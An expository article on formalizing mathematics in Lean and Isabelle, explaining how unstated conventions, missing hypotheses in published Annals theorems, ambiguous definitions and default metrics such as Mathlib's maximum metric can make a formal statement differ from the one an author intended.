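# Unstated conventions and implicit structure in the machine formalization of mathematics

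## What does a proof assistant check, and what does it take on trust?

Formalizing mathematics means writing definitions, theorems and proofs in a language so precise that a computer can check every step. A proof assistant is a program that provides such a language and does the checking. Two widely used ones are Lean, which Leonardo de Moura launched at Microsoft Research in 2013, and Isabelle, which dates from the 1980s. Mathematicians have turned to these programs when human referees could not settle whether a proof was correct. For example, Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, relied on computer calculations that were hard to verify by hand. A large team spent ten years formalizing it in Isabelle and a related system, HOL Light (Lee, 2026, *(auto)formalization, but why*).

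Mathematical authors often leave conventions unstated because they expect readers to know them, such as that every function in a paper is measurable (roughly, regular enough to integrate). They also rely on implicit structure, meaning the metric, order or operations that a text uses on a set without naming them. Some words, such as "open", make sense only relative to an ambient space, the larger space in which the author is working. The interval from 0 to 1, including 0 but not 1, is open in the nonnegative real numbers but not in the real line. Other phrases carry a presupposition, something that must be true for the phrase to refer to anything. For example, "the least element of S" presupposes that S has one. Formalizing a text in a proof assistant requires a definite choice at each of these points. If a choice differs from what the author had in mind, the proof assistant may accept a correct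 proof of a theorem the author didn't intend.

### Statements, proofs and the kernel

A formal statement is a claim written in the proof assistant's language, and it may be true or false. Anyone can write 2 + 2 = 5 in Lean and give it a name, but that doesn't prove it. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guidelines for people who announce results, uses this example because newcomers do confuse a statement with its proof.

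A formal proof derives the statement from axioms by fixed rules of inference. This derivation is called the proof object. "Proof" can also mean the proof script, which is what a user usually types. A script is a series of commands, called tactics, that direct the search for a derivation ("simplify this", "use induction on n"). *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) carefully distinguishes the two senses.

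The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that checks whether a proof establishes its formal statement. Isabelle's kernel follows a design that Robin Milner devised in the 1970s for an earlier system, Edinburgh LCF. Theorems are values of a special data type that only the logic's inference rules can produce, so the system doesn't need to store their proofs. In Lean's logic, a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type. Lean's kernel is a type checker, which confirms that the expression has the required type. The expression remains available afterwards, so independent programs can check it again. In both systems the tactics are outside the kernel, so a faulty tactic may fail to find a proof, but it cannot by itself make the kernel accept a false theorem.

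The two systems also use different logics. Isabelle supports several, and by far the most important is higher-order logic, which allows quantification over functions and sets as well as individual objects. Isabelle with this logic is called Isabelle/HOL. Lean uses dependent type theory, where a type may depend on a value, as "vectors of length n" depends on n.

Users build on libraries so that they don't have to define the real numbers afresh for each theorem. Lean's main library is Mathlib, which in July 2026 held 283,067 theorems and 134,678 definitions from 772 contributors, by the count in the lecture *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. Rothgang's *Introduction to Mathlib* lists 60 reviewers, 28 of whom are maintainers who can accept contributions. Human review matters because the kernel cannot check whether a definition named "prime" defines primes.

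### Elaboration

Even in a proof assistant, users leave some details unstated. The Lean community gives the example of a function that takes x, y and z and returns f (x + y) z. This expression doesn't specify the types of x, y and z, which of the many operations written "+" applies, or whether f takes further, unwritten arguments. Elaboration fills in these details before the expression reaches the kernel.

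Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes how Lean processes source text. A parser turns the characters into a syntax tree, and macros, which are abbreviations, expand into more basic syntax. The elaborator then produces a fully explicit expression in the core logic, mainly through unification and type class search. Unification matches expressions against each other and solves for the missing pieces. For example, if the text compares a natural number n with 3, this 3 must be a natural number too. A type class attaches a standard structure to a type so that the system can find it automatically. The library declares that the natural numbers have an addition, and when a "+" appears between two natural numbers, the elaborator looks up that declaration and inserts the operation. Isabelle also has type classes, but they differ from Lean's in detail.

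The kernel checks the explicit expression it receives and does no unification or searching. Whatever the elaborator inserted is therefore part of the theorem, and a user who never looks at the explicit form may not know what was inserted. The same string of characters can yield quite different statements. For example, "aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for n ≥ 3" is Fermat's Last Theorem if a, b and c are declared as positive whole numbers, but it is false if they are declared as positive real numbers, since equality holds when n = 3, a = b = 1 and c is the cube root of 2.

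### A false "Fermat's Last Theorem" that compiles

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem, published a short warning, *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, on the Xena blog in November 2026. Buzzard's example has two lines of code after a line that imports Mathlib. Lean ignores the comments, which follow the double dashes.

```
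def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=            -- a name for a statement
  ∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n    -- the statement itself
```

`Prop` is Lean's type of statements. The second line means that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean compiles this without error, but the statement is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. It also fails when only one of a, b and c is 0, since 0ⁿ + 1ⁿ = 1ⁿ for every n ≥ 3.

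Fermat's claim was about positive integers. Some authors start the natural numbers at 1 and others at 0, but a reader of a paper about Fermat's equation hardly notices which, because nobody would count 0³ + 0³ = 0³ as a solution. The formal version has to exclude such cases explicitly. Mathlib's version is that the equation has no *nontrivial* solution in the natural numbers, and it expresses "nontrivial" through three extra hypotheses, that a, b and c are each nonzero. This reading of "nontrivial" is right only for some number systems. According to Mathlib's documentation, the version that excludes only zero is false for polynomials, but a relaxed version is true if it also allows solutions made of invertible elements, or of such elements multiplied by a common factor.

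The example pulls apart three questions that people tend to run together when they call a theorem "checked in Lean":

- Is the statement well formed?
- Does the proof establish it?
- Is it the statement that somebody meant?

Buzzard's two lines are well formed, but no proof of them will ever compile. Their negation is easy to prove, with the numbers 0, 0, 0 and 3 as a counterexample. Lean's elaborator and kernel check the lines and the proof mechanically, but they cannot check whether the lines express Fermat's Last Theorem. According to Lean's reference manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

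This mistake is relatively easy to catch, because the missing hypotheses made the statement false and anyone who tried to prove it would get stuck and look for the reason. Other mistakes make a statement easier to prove. The lecture on auto-formalization gives a theorem named `primes_are_odd`, which states that a number p is odd if p is prime and p equals 4. No such p exists, so the theorem holds vacuously. Lean accepts the statement and a one-line proof of it, although the name suggests a far more interesting result. Since the proof succeeds, a person has to read the hypotheses to find the problem.

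### What remains on trust

Lean has a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on. For ordinary mathematics, the list should contain at most three: that two statements which imply each other are equal, a form of the axiom of choice, and a rule for dividing a type into equivalence classes. If a proof has a gap, which Lean users mark with the word `sorry`, the list includes an extra axiom. The command does not list assumptions made in the theorem's statement. In a project that the lecture describes, some corollaries depend on a type class for which the project supplies no instance. These corollaries are logically sound, but there may be nothing they apply to.

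The kernel is also software and can have bugs. On July 28, 2026, Lean (2026) released a fix for one that had allowed a malicious program to get a proof of "false" accepted, and from "false" every other statement follows. The usual defense is to check the same proof with several kernels written by different programmers. A tool called comparator does this, and it also guards against tampering with the statement. Someone trustworthy writes a challenge file, which fixes the formal statement and leaves the proof blank. Comparator then verifies that the submitted theorem matches the challenge exactly, including every definition it uses, and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. The result still depends on the challenge file being correct, and the manual lists human error in that file among the remaining assumptions.

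How much a reader must check to trust a formal statement depends on the definitions it uses. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated with only whole numbers, addition and powers. For the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry, Buzzard points to a proposed Lean version whose *statement* rests on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, and about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-generated library determine what that theorem means. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the library's definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. He considered the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

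A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups is good evidence that the library defines the groups on its list correctly. If the library had defined the largest sporadic group, the Monster, incorrectly, the real Monster would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and so impossible to prove. The proof is weaker evidence against a definition that is too loose. If a definition admitted every group, the classification would be trivial and the proof would still go through.

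### Autoformalization

Until recently people did nearly all of this writing by hand. Autoformalization is the machine translation of informal mathematics into a formal language. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) dates the term to 2018 and surveys 81 papers, most of which define it loosely or not at all. The paper's own definition requires the output to be well formed and equivalent in meaning to the input, by some stated criterion of equivalence. Because no program can inspect an author's meaning, the paper adds a validation criterion, a computable substitute for the equivalence criterion. Successful compilation is a weak substitute, as the false Fermat example shows.

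The word covers three tasks, and being faithful to the source means something different in each.

Translating a *statement* involves no proof. The machine gets a sentence such as "the square root of 2 is irrational" and has to produce a formal statement. The translation is faithful if it means what the informal sentence was intended to mean. A misformalization is a formal statement that the system accepts as well formed but that is not faithful. Many misformalizations come from the gaps described above, including the default values that libraries assign to expressions mathematicians call undefined (in Lean, 1/0 = 0).

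When a machine formalizes a *proof*, it starts from a formal statement and searches for a derivation. If the kernel accepts the derivation, that is enough to establish the statement, even if the derivation has nothing in common with the author's proof. Faithfulness matters only if the aim is to check the author's own argument. Lee describes how a project on Maryna Viazovska's sphere-packing theorem replaced a technical part of the published proof with a more direct argument. The theorem is still proved, but the formal proof gives no evidence about whether the replaced part is correct.

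A *whole text* combines definitions, lemmas, theorems and proofs. Each definition and statement has to be faithful, because an error in an early definition changes the meaning of everything that uses it. The main theorem also has to be present. By Buzzard's count, the Lean code for around 38 of 290 papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 does not state the main theorem.

By late 2026 machines could do this for some of the hardest mathematics. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that in August a team of the company's AI agents wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, with some 13 million lines and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Buzzard compiled the proof, ran comparator on it and found that it checks out. He wrote in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that formalization of new research "on the fly" would follow.

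Humans in that project wrote one line of Lean, the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and comparator confirmed that it matches Mathlib's. The agents wrote all the other statements and reviewed each other's, which caught several false ones early, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. These statements do not have to match their labels for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to be correct, since the kernel checked the whole chain down to the axioms. But a mismatch matters to anyone who wants to reuse part of the proof. For example, the agents proved Mazur's theorem and Ribet's theorem, two deep results on which the argument depends, only in the special cases it needs, so a mathematician who reuses either theorem has to read the formal statement to find out which case it covers.

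## What do published mathematical texts leave unsaid?

Published theorem statements sometimes omit hypotheses, even after refereeing. The best evidence comes from AnnalsChallenge, a set of fifty theorems that Buzzard and six colleagues wrote in Lean by hand. Each is the main result of a paper in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the top journals in pure mathematics. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, list ten slips in nine of the fifty papers, mostly missing hypotheses.

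The gaps in such texts are mostly of four kinds. Authors omit hypotheses that exclude trivial cases, and regularity conditions such as measurability. They use words that have several definitions without choosing one, and they don't always say what a constant may depend on. (They also leave metrics and ambient spaces unnamed.)

### Fifty theorems from the *Annals*

The team read all 207 papers in volumes 191 to 203, which run from 2020 to mid-2026, and graded each main theorem from 1 to 5 by how hard it would be to state in Lean. Grade 1 means Mathlib already has every definition the statement needs, and grade 5 means formalizing the definitions alone would be a major research project. Starting with the easiest statements, the team spent ten months formalizing 36 of the 40 papers in grade 1, 11 of the 37 in grade 2, 3 of the 56 in grade 3 and none of the 74 in grades 4 and 5.

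The sample therefore favors theorems that are easy to state. It includes 8 of the 13 papers in combinatorics, but only 2 of the 29 on partial differential equations and none of the 16 on Lie groups. Nine papers in fifty is the rate for this sample, not an estimate for the whole journal. The rate could well be higher in differential equations, where a word like "solution" has several meanings.

Where a printed statement had a gap or an error, the team corrected it to what the author presumably meant, or asked the author when that was unclear. Team members then reviewed every formal statement by hand. Next, AI models audited each file three times: Claude Fable 5, then GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, then Claude Fable 5 again. The team prompted the models to look for subtle errors in the statement or in any definition it relied on, and suggested testing special cases.

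For 32 papers the audits found nothing of mathematical significance. For 7 they found that the paper had omitted an assumption without which the theorem is false. For the remaining 11 they found mistakes in the team's own formalization, which the team fixed before release. So people who knew Lean well, had the paper in front of them and had colleagues checking their work still got more than a fifth of the statements wrong. (Formal Conjectures, a much larger Lean collection, has also needed hundreds of corrections.)

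Nobody has found another misformalization in AnnalsChallenge since its release. By October 2, 2026, outside groups using AI provers had submitted accepted proofs of 40 of the 50 statements. Those 40 are therefore true as stated, though any of them could still be weaker than the theorem in its original paper.

Human reviewers had already caught two of the ten slips. One was a misprint, "least real number" instead of "greatest". The other was a missing measurability condition in a theorem described below.

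### Cases too small to be interesting

Authors usually have a large or general case in mind and don't explicitly exclude tiny ones. For example, *On a conjecture of Marton*, by Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao, proves that if a set A grows little when added to itself, then a few shifted copies of some subgroup cover A, and this subgroup has no more elements than A. The formal version in Lean requires A to be nonempty, because an empty A would need a subgroup with no elements, and every subgroup contains 0.

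The threshold theorem needs a little more setting up. Frankston, Kahn and colleagues (2019), in *Thresholds versus fractional expectation-thresholds*, consider a random subset of a finite set X, which includes each element independently with probability p. Let F be an increasing family of subsets, meaning that if a set is in F then so is every larger set. The threshold p_c(F) is the p at which the random subset is in F exactly half the time. The theorem provides a constant K, the same for every X and F, such that

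p_c(F) ≤ K · q_f(F) · log ℓ(F).

Here q_f(F) is a simple lower bound on the threshold, and ℓ(F) is the size of the largest minimal member of F. (A member is minimal if no smaller set inside it is also in F.)

Let X have a single element x, and let {x} be the only member of F. The random subset is in F with probability p, so the threshold is 1/2. The only minimal member has one element, so ℓ(F) = 1 and log ℓ(F) = 0. The right-hand side is therefore 0 for every K, and the theorem would give 1/2 ≤ 0. The inequality fails in the same way for any property of the form "contains at least one of these elements". The formal version in Lean, *Thresholds versus fractional expectation-thresholds*, therefore requires ℓ(F) to be at least 2.

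Frankston and colleagues replace ℓ(F) in their derivation with a larger number, at most a constant multiple of it, and remark that they did this "fussily" to cover small values. If ℓ(F) is 2 or more, the replacement multiplies the logarithm by a bounded factor, which a larger K absorbs, but if ℓ(F) is 1, the logarithm is zero and no choice of K can compensate.

*Galois groups of random integer polynomials and van der Waerden's Conjecture* (Bhargava, 2021) counts polynomials xⁿ + a₁xⁿ⁻¹ + … + aₙ whose coefficients are whole numbers between −H and H. Most of them have the full symmetric group Sₙ as their Galois group, the group of symmetries among the roots. The theorem is that Eₙ(H), the number that don't, is O(Hⁿ⁻¹), that is, at most a constant times Hⁿ⁻¹. The abstract gives this bound "for all degrees n", but there is an exception at a small degree.

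For n = 2 the bound would be a constant times H. A quadratic belongs to the exceptions exactly when it factors as (x + r)(x + s) with whole numbers r and s. Counting only positive r and s already gives this:

| H | Exceptional quadratics with r, s > 0 | Divided by H |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 245 | 2.45 |
| 1,000 | 3,549 | 3.55 |

The last column grows roughly like half the logarithm of H, so no constant works. The Lean version requires n ≥ 3. An attentive reader could have guessed this, because Bhargava also quotes van der Waerden's 1936 bound, whose exponent involves division by n − 2. Another paper on the problem, *Towards van der Waerden's conjecture*, uses the same symbol Eₙ(H) but counts only irreducible polynomials, those that don't factor. With that definition, n = 2 is not an exception, since every irreducible quadratic has the full group S₂.

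It is less clear that the last example is a slip. Guth and Maynard (2024), in *New large value estimates for Dirichlet polynomials*, study the sum of bₙnⁱᵗ over n from N to 2N, where each coefficient bₙ has absolute value at most 1. They ask how many points t between 0 and T, at least 1 apart, can make this sum V or larger in absolute value. Their bound on the number R of such points is

R ≤ T^o(1) · (N²/V² + N^(18/5)/V⁴ + T·N^(12/5)/V⁴),

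where o(1) stands for a quantity that tends to 0. Take N = T = 1, let both coefficients be 1, and take the single point t = 0. The sum is 1 + 1 = 2, so V = 2 is allowed and R = 1. The bracket is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 3/8. The factor in front is a power of 1, hence 1, and the theorem would give 1 ≤ 3/8.

This cannot happen for T above 1, because o(1) restricts the exponent only in the limit. At any particular T, R is at most T + 1. A sum of N + 1 such terms is at most 2N, so V is at most 2N and the bracket is at least 1/4. Multiplying the bracket by 4(T + 1) therefore always gives at least R, and that factor equals some power of T unless T = 1.

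Guth and Maynard explain in the notation section of *New large value estimates for Dirichlet polynomials* that o(1) refers to T going to infinity, so a mathematician reading the theorem that way would never try T = 1. The Lean version has to cover every T it does not exclude, and it adds the conditions T > 1, N > 0 and V > 0. Without the condition on V, one could take V = −1,000,000. Every absolute value exceeds this, so all points would qualify while the fractions in the bound became tiny, and the bound could fail.

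### Measurability and finiteness

Analysts routinely assume that their functions and sets are regular enough for the operations they perform on them. For example, Alex Cohen proved, in a theorem on fractal uncertainty, that only a small part of a function f can lie on a set X full of holes if the Fourier transform of f (its decomposition into frequencies) vanishes outside another such set, Y. The size of that part is an integral over X, so X has to be measurable, but the printed theorem omits this condition. The formalization team noticed the omission during human review and asked Cohen about it. The Lean version of *Fractal uncertainty in higher dimensions* now requires both sets to be measurable. Every set an analyst is likely to write down is measurable, and mathematicians normally use the axiom of choice to construct one that isn't.

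A theorem by Jinyoung Park and Huy Tuan Pham depends on an average, E, being neither zero nor infinite. The theorem concerns a finite set X and a collection Λ of functions, each of which gives every element of X a nonnegative weight. The value of a subset of X is the supremum of its total weight over all functions in Λ, and E is the average value of a random subset that includes each element with probability p. Park and Pham proved that, for a suitable constant L, the subsets with value at least L·E have a small cover. A cover is a list of sets such that every subset in question contains at least one of them. It is small if the sum of pᵏ over its sets is at most 1/2, where k is the number of elements in each set.

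The theorem fails when Λ contains only the function that is 0 everywhere. Every value and E are then 0, so every subset qualifies, including the empty one. Only the empty set fits inside the empty set, and it adds p⁰ = 1 to the total, which is too much. The theorem can also fail when E is infinite. Let X have one element, let Λ contain arbitrarily large weights, and let p = 0.9. The one-element subset qualifies, and the smallest possible total for covering it is 0.9, which is also too much.

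The last step of the proof in *On a conjecture of Talagrand on selector processes* derives a contradiction from E ≥ (L/L′)·E, where L > L′. This is a contradiction only if E is positive and finite, so the Lean version includes 0 < E < ∞ as a hypothesis.

### One word, several definitions

Sometimes a word or symbol has more than one definition, and the text doesn't specify which applies. *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements* (Ma, 2026) lists six formal readings of the ordinary sign for the integral of f from a to b, which can give different results. For example, the improper Riemann integral of sin x / x from 1 to infinity exists because the area up to the upper limit, with area below the axis counted as negative, approaches a finite number as that limit grows. But the total area is infinite when all of it is counted as positive, so the function has no Lebesgue integral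 on this interval. Whether "this integral exists" is true therefore depends on whether the text uses the Riemann definition, as in a calculus course, or the Lebesgue definition, as in a course on measure theory.

The Fourier transform has the same problem, since its textbook formula is an integral. The formula applies directly if the absolute value of f has a finite integral over the whole line, which is not true of sin x / x. The square of sin x / x does have a finite integral, and analysts define the transform of such square-integrable functions as a limit. They use another definition for distributions, which are generalized functions such as an idealized point mass. Cohen's theorem is about square-integrable functions, so the Lean version uses the definition by limits.

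A classical solution of a differential equation has all the derivatives that appear in the equation and satisfies it at every point. A weak solution only has to satisfy it in an averaged sense, and there are several notions of weak solution. The choice between these definitions can matter a great deal. For example, the Euler equations describe a fluid without friction, and in 1993 Vladimir Scheffer constructed a weak solution of them in which a fluid at rest starts to move with no force acting on it and later comes to rest again. Tarek Elgindi proved that much smoother solutions of these equations can break down in finite time. The Lean version of *Finite-time singularity formation for C^{1,α} solutions to the incompressible Euler equations* has its own definition of a solution up to a given time, with separate conditions on how smooth the velocity must be.

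Browning and colleagues were surprised by how much trouble they had identifying the intended definition of a solution, and report that it is not always clear even from the definitions in the paper. A wrong choice is also harder to notice than a missing hypothesis, because a theorem about the wrong kind of solution may still be true.

### What a constant may depend on

Many theorems in analysis and number theory have the form "A is at most a constant times B". The strength of such a theorem depends on which variables the constant is allowed to vary with. In Lean, the order of the quantifiers determines this, because a constant can depend only on variables introduced before it.

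In Cohen's theorem, a small number h measures how fine the holes in X and Y are. The theorem bounds the size of the part of f on X by C·hᵝ times the size of f, with β positive. In the Lean version, C and β come before h, so one pair has to work for every h, and the bound shrinks as h does. If C could depend on h, choosing C = h⁻ᵝ would make the bound equal to the size of f, reducing the theorem to the trivial fact that a part of f is no larger than the whole.

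It is a mistake to read the constant in Bhargava's O(Hⁿ⁻¹) bound as independent of n. The polynomials with aₙ = 0 are all among the exceptions that the theorem counts, and there are (2H + 1)ⁿ⁻¹ of them, which is more than 2ⁿ⁻¹ times Hⁿ⁻¹, so the constant has to grow with n. The printed theorem does not mark this dependence, although Bhargava uses a subscript in related results to mark dependence on another parameter. *Towards van der Waerden's conjecture* has a subscript n in the corresponding place. The Lean version of *Galois groups of random integer polynomials and van der Waerden's Conjecture* fixes n before the O appears, which allows the constant to depend on n. The Lean version of *Hessian estimates for the sigma-2 equation in dimension four* instead makes the constant a function, whose input shows what it depends on.

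### Why readers are rarely misled

Authors write like this because complete statements are long and they know their readers can supply what is missing. Frankston and colleagues are unusually open about it, saying that, "following a standard abuse", they will pretend that large numbers are integers. One of their theorems is about a random subset with (Kκ⁻¹ log ℓ)·|X| elements, which is rarely a whole number. Anyone who can follow the proof will understand that the size is rounded, and rounding symbols in every formula would make the proof harder to read.

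In *The Language of Mathematics* (2013), Mohan Ganesalingam treats mathematical prose as a linguist would treat any other language. He aims for a method to determine the complete meaning of a mathematical text, including both words and symbols. A central idea is that readers resolve ambiguity through types, the kinds of object involved. In the threshold paper, for example, X with a subscript p is a random subset that includes each element with probability p, and X with a subscript m is a random subset with exactly m elements. Readers can tell them apart because p is a probability and m is a whole number. But the paper also has sequences X₁, X₂, and so on, whose subscripts are whole numbers too. Types can't distinguish a term of such a sequence from a random subset with m elements, so the authors promise never to use the two meanings close together.

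Readers can also disregard a definition when it gets in the way. Kira Hamman, reviewing Ganesalingam's book for the Mathematical Association of America, mentions that everyone regards the natural numbers as a subset of the rationals. They aren't a subset in the usual construction from sets, which defines a rational number as a class of pairs of integers.

In 1967 the Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn began Automath, one of the first languages in which a computer could check mathematics. He later described a "mathematical vernacular", a precise version of the mixture of words and formulas that mathematicians write at their best. It keeps nouns and adjectives, so one can still write about "an isosceles triangle", but each line has a context that lists the variables and assumptions in force. In *The design of mathematical language*, Avigad similarly describes mathematical language as more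 regimented than natural language but more expressive than conventional formal systems.

Neither types nor a vernacular with explicit contexts would have supplied the condition n ≥ 3 in Bhargava's theorem. Types cannot separate 2 from 3, since both are whole numbers, and explicit contexts would only show that the author had put no condition on n. The reader gets the condition from the proof, from the formula that divides by n − 2, or from trying a few quadratics. Sometimes the missing hypothesis is elsewhere in the paper. A theorem by Javier Fernández de Bobadilla and Tomasz Pełka on families of singular surfaces and their higher-dimensional analogues needs every member of the family to pass through the origin, but this condition appears only in the abstract and a corollary, not in the theorem.

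### How much do the slips matter?

Browning and colleagues call the slips "essentially all trivial", and for the mathematics that seems right. The proofs can all be repaired, usually by adding one short hypothesis, and it's hard to imagine anyone citing the threshold theorem for a set with one element. Making all ten corrections would have improved the papers very little.

A false trivial case does more harm in a proof assistant, because in logic it is as bad as any other false statement. If a Lean project takes the printed threshold theorem as an axiom to save the work of proving it, the one-element example yields 1/2 ≤ 0. Since this is false, any statement can then be proved.

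The view that the gaps are trivial also fits the missing hypotheses better than it fits the ambiguous definitions. Browning and colleagues thank twelve authors for answering questions about their work. The questions came from mathematicians who had experience with formalization and access to the complete papers.

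## Which metric and which ambient space does the formal text use when the informal one names none?

In a proof assistant, the metric usually comes from the type the formalizer gives the points. If a paper about the plane mentions the distance from (0, 0) to (3, 4), readers will take it to be 5. In Lean, the formula for the distance looks the same whichever type the points have, but its value depends on the type. It is 5 if the points have type `EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 2)`, and 4 if they have type `ℝ × ℝ`, the type of pairs of real numbers, which most people would try first.

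Ambient spaces depend on the type too. Unless the formal text names a smaller set, "open" means open in the whole type.

### How the search finds a metric

A Lean user writes `dist p q` for the distance between p and q, but `dist` also takes two arguments that the user doesn't write: the type of the points, and a structure that supplies a distance on that type. The elaborator gets the type from p and q and finds the structure by type class search. *Use and abuse of instance parameters in the Lean mathematical library* (Baanen, 2022) describes this search in Lean 3, the version then in use. The candidates are the assumptions of the theorem at hand and every library declaration marked `instance`. The search tries them in turn and takes the first that fits. If an instance has requirements of its own, the search tries to meet each of them in the same way, and if it fails, it moves on to the next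 candidate. Mathlib already had over 8,000 instances in February 2022.

For the two points above, the search goes roughly like this:

1. The points are pairs of reals, so Lean needs a metric on `ℝ × ℝ`.
2. Mathlib has an instance that gives a metric on α × β whenever α and β have metrics. Here α and β are both ℝ.
3. ℝ has a metric, |x − y|.
4. The elaborator builds the metric on pairs from these parts and inserts it.

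The instance in step 2 takes the larger of the two coordinate distances, according to Mathlib's *Products of pseudometric spaces and other constructions*. This maximum metric, or supremum metric, gives max(3, 4) = 4 here. The search uses only the type, so a comment above the theorem mentioning the Euclidean plane has no effect.

`Fin 2` is a type with two elements, which number the coordinates. Mathlib's *L^p distance on finite products of metric spaces* defines a whole family of distances, one for each number p. In the plane the formula is

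d(x, y) = (|x₁ − y₁|ᵖ + |x₂ − y₂|ᵖ)^(1/p),

and `EuclideanSpace` uses p = 2, which gives √(9 + 16) = 5. The family needs a type of its own because the ordinary type of coordinate lists, `Fin 2 → ℝ`, already has the maximum metric. Mathlib therefore makes a copy of that type under a new name and attaches the other distance to the copy.

Isabelle's *Product Vector* instead defines the distance on a product as the square root of the sum of the squared coordinate distances, so on `real × real` the answer is 5. Translating a theorem from Isabelle to Lean symbol by symbol can therefore change its meaning.

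### A unit disc with area 4

The unit disc is the set of points at distance less than 1 from the origin. In the maximum metric, it is a square with sides of length 2, because it contains exactly the points whose coordinates both lie between −1 and 1.

| Type of the points | Distance from (0, 0) to (3, 4) | Area of the unit disc |
|---|---|---|
| Lean, `ℝ × ℝ` | 4 | 4 |
| Lean, `Fin 2 → ℝ` | 4 | 4 |
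| Lean, `EuclideanSpace ℝ (Fin 2)` | 5 | π |
| Lean, complex numbers | 5 | π |
| Isabelle, `real × real` | 5 | π |

"The unit disc has area π" is therefore true in some of these encodings and false in others. Mathlib's contributors met this problem when they proved the formula for the area of a circle, the ninth theorem on Freek Wiedijk's list of 100 well-known theorems. Mathlib's *Freek № 9* works in `ℝ × ℝ` but defines the disc by a formula, as the pairs with x² + y² < r². According to a comment in the file, the library's own definition of a ball would give "a square, not a disc". The contributors would have preferred a ball in `EuclideanSpace`, but their proof needed theorems that Mathlib then had only for products. Mathlib's *Volume of balls* covers `EuclideanSpace` and the complex numbers, where the area of a ball is πr². In Isabelle, Eberl's *The Volume of an n-Dimensional Ball* proves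 a single formula for every Euclidean type, including pairs of reals.

The choice of metric usually does not affect whether a theorem is true. In the plane, the Euclidean distance is never smaller than the maximum distance and never more than √2 times as large. The two metrics therefore have the same open, compact and bounded sets and the same continuous functions. A theorem that says only that some constant exists also remains true, though the constant may change.

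Theorems about exact distances do not carry over from the Euclidean metric to the maximum metric. No four points in the Euclidean plane are all at distance 1 from each other. In the maximum metric, the four corners of a unit square are all at distance 1 from each other, because the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1) also has length 1. Anyone who tried to prove the Euclidean theorem for `ℝ × ℝ` with its maximum metric would get stuck and probably find the reason, as with the false version of Fermat's Last Theorem.

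The wrong metric can also make a theorem easy. Geometers ask how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart, and in the Euclidean plane the number is at most a constant times n^(4/3). In the maximum metric, if half of the points lie on the left side of a unit square and half on the right side, every point on the left is at distance exactly 1 from every point on the right, which gives n²/4 pairs. If a formalizer used `ℝ × ℝ` and asked for a configuration with many such pairs, Lean would accept this one, even though it is irrelevant to the original problem.

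### Why Mathlib keeps the maximum metric

Mathlib's *chore(topology,analysis): make the sup metric and norm computable* lets Lean evaluate the norm of the vector (3, 4) and print a sequence of 4s. The result is 4 rather than the Euclidean 5 because the sup norm takes the largest absolute value among the coordinates. The accompanying note jokes that the computation is useless except for showing readers that the norm is not Euclidean, "a common source of confusion". Under the sup metric, a sphere in three dimensions is the surface of a cube, so Mathlib's *feat(topology/metric_space/basic): decomposition of a "sphere" hypercube* mentions a "sphere" with surface area 24r².

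There are practical reasons for the default. In a discussion that Doll (2022) started in *prod of inner product spaces*, Heather Macbeth pointed out that Mathlib defines the square root much later than the maximum, so the Euclidean formula isn't available where the library first needs a metric on pairs. Yaël Dillies was working on a proof that depended on balls being cubes. Doll doubted that anybody would volunteer to change the default.

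Doll noticed the problem because the maximum metric rules out angles. If a norm comes from an inner product, then ‖x + y‖² + ‖x − y‖² = 2‖x‖² + 2‖y‖² for all x and y. For x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1) with the maximum norm, the left side is 1 + 1 = 2 and the right side is 4, so no inner product fits. A user who asks for the inner product of two elements of `ℝ × ℝ` therefore gets an error message, because the search finds nothing, but a request for their distance returns the maximum metric's value without warning.

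Until recently, even a user who chose `EuclideanSpace` could end up with the wrong norm. Lin (2025), in *How do I use the default norm for EuclideanSpace?*, was proving that a compact subset of d-dimensional space contains only finitely many points with whole-number coordinates. The theorem mentioned `EuclideanSpace`, but its function returned plain coordinate lists, and Lean interpreted ‖x‖ in the proof as the maximum norm. `EuclideanSpace` was then just another name for the type of those lists, and Lean sometimes unfolded the definition. The theorem is true for both norms, since they have the same compact sets, so Lin noticed the problem only because the proof needed the Euclidean norm.

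In a discussion that Loreaux (2024) started in *defeq abuse in `WithLp`*, Eric Wieser wrote that Mathlib's reviewers usually caught such mix-ups but new users still ran into them. The library has since made the copy a separate structure. Mathlib's *The WithLp type synonym* has two functions, `toLp` and `ofLp`, that convert between the copy and the original. Lean now reports a type error if a user forgets to convert, but this cannot help someone who uses `ℝ × ℝ` throughout for a theorem about the Euclidean plane.

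### Matrices have no default norm

For matrices Mathlib does the opposite. It defines several norms but makes none of them the default, "because there are several natural choices", as Mathlib's *Matrices as a normed space* puts it. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) has a different size in each of them:

| Norm | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Entrywise supremum | largest absolute value of an entry | 1 |
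| L∞ operator norm | largest sum of absolute values in a row | 2 |
| Frobenius | square root of the sum of squared entries | √3 ≈ 1.73 |
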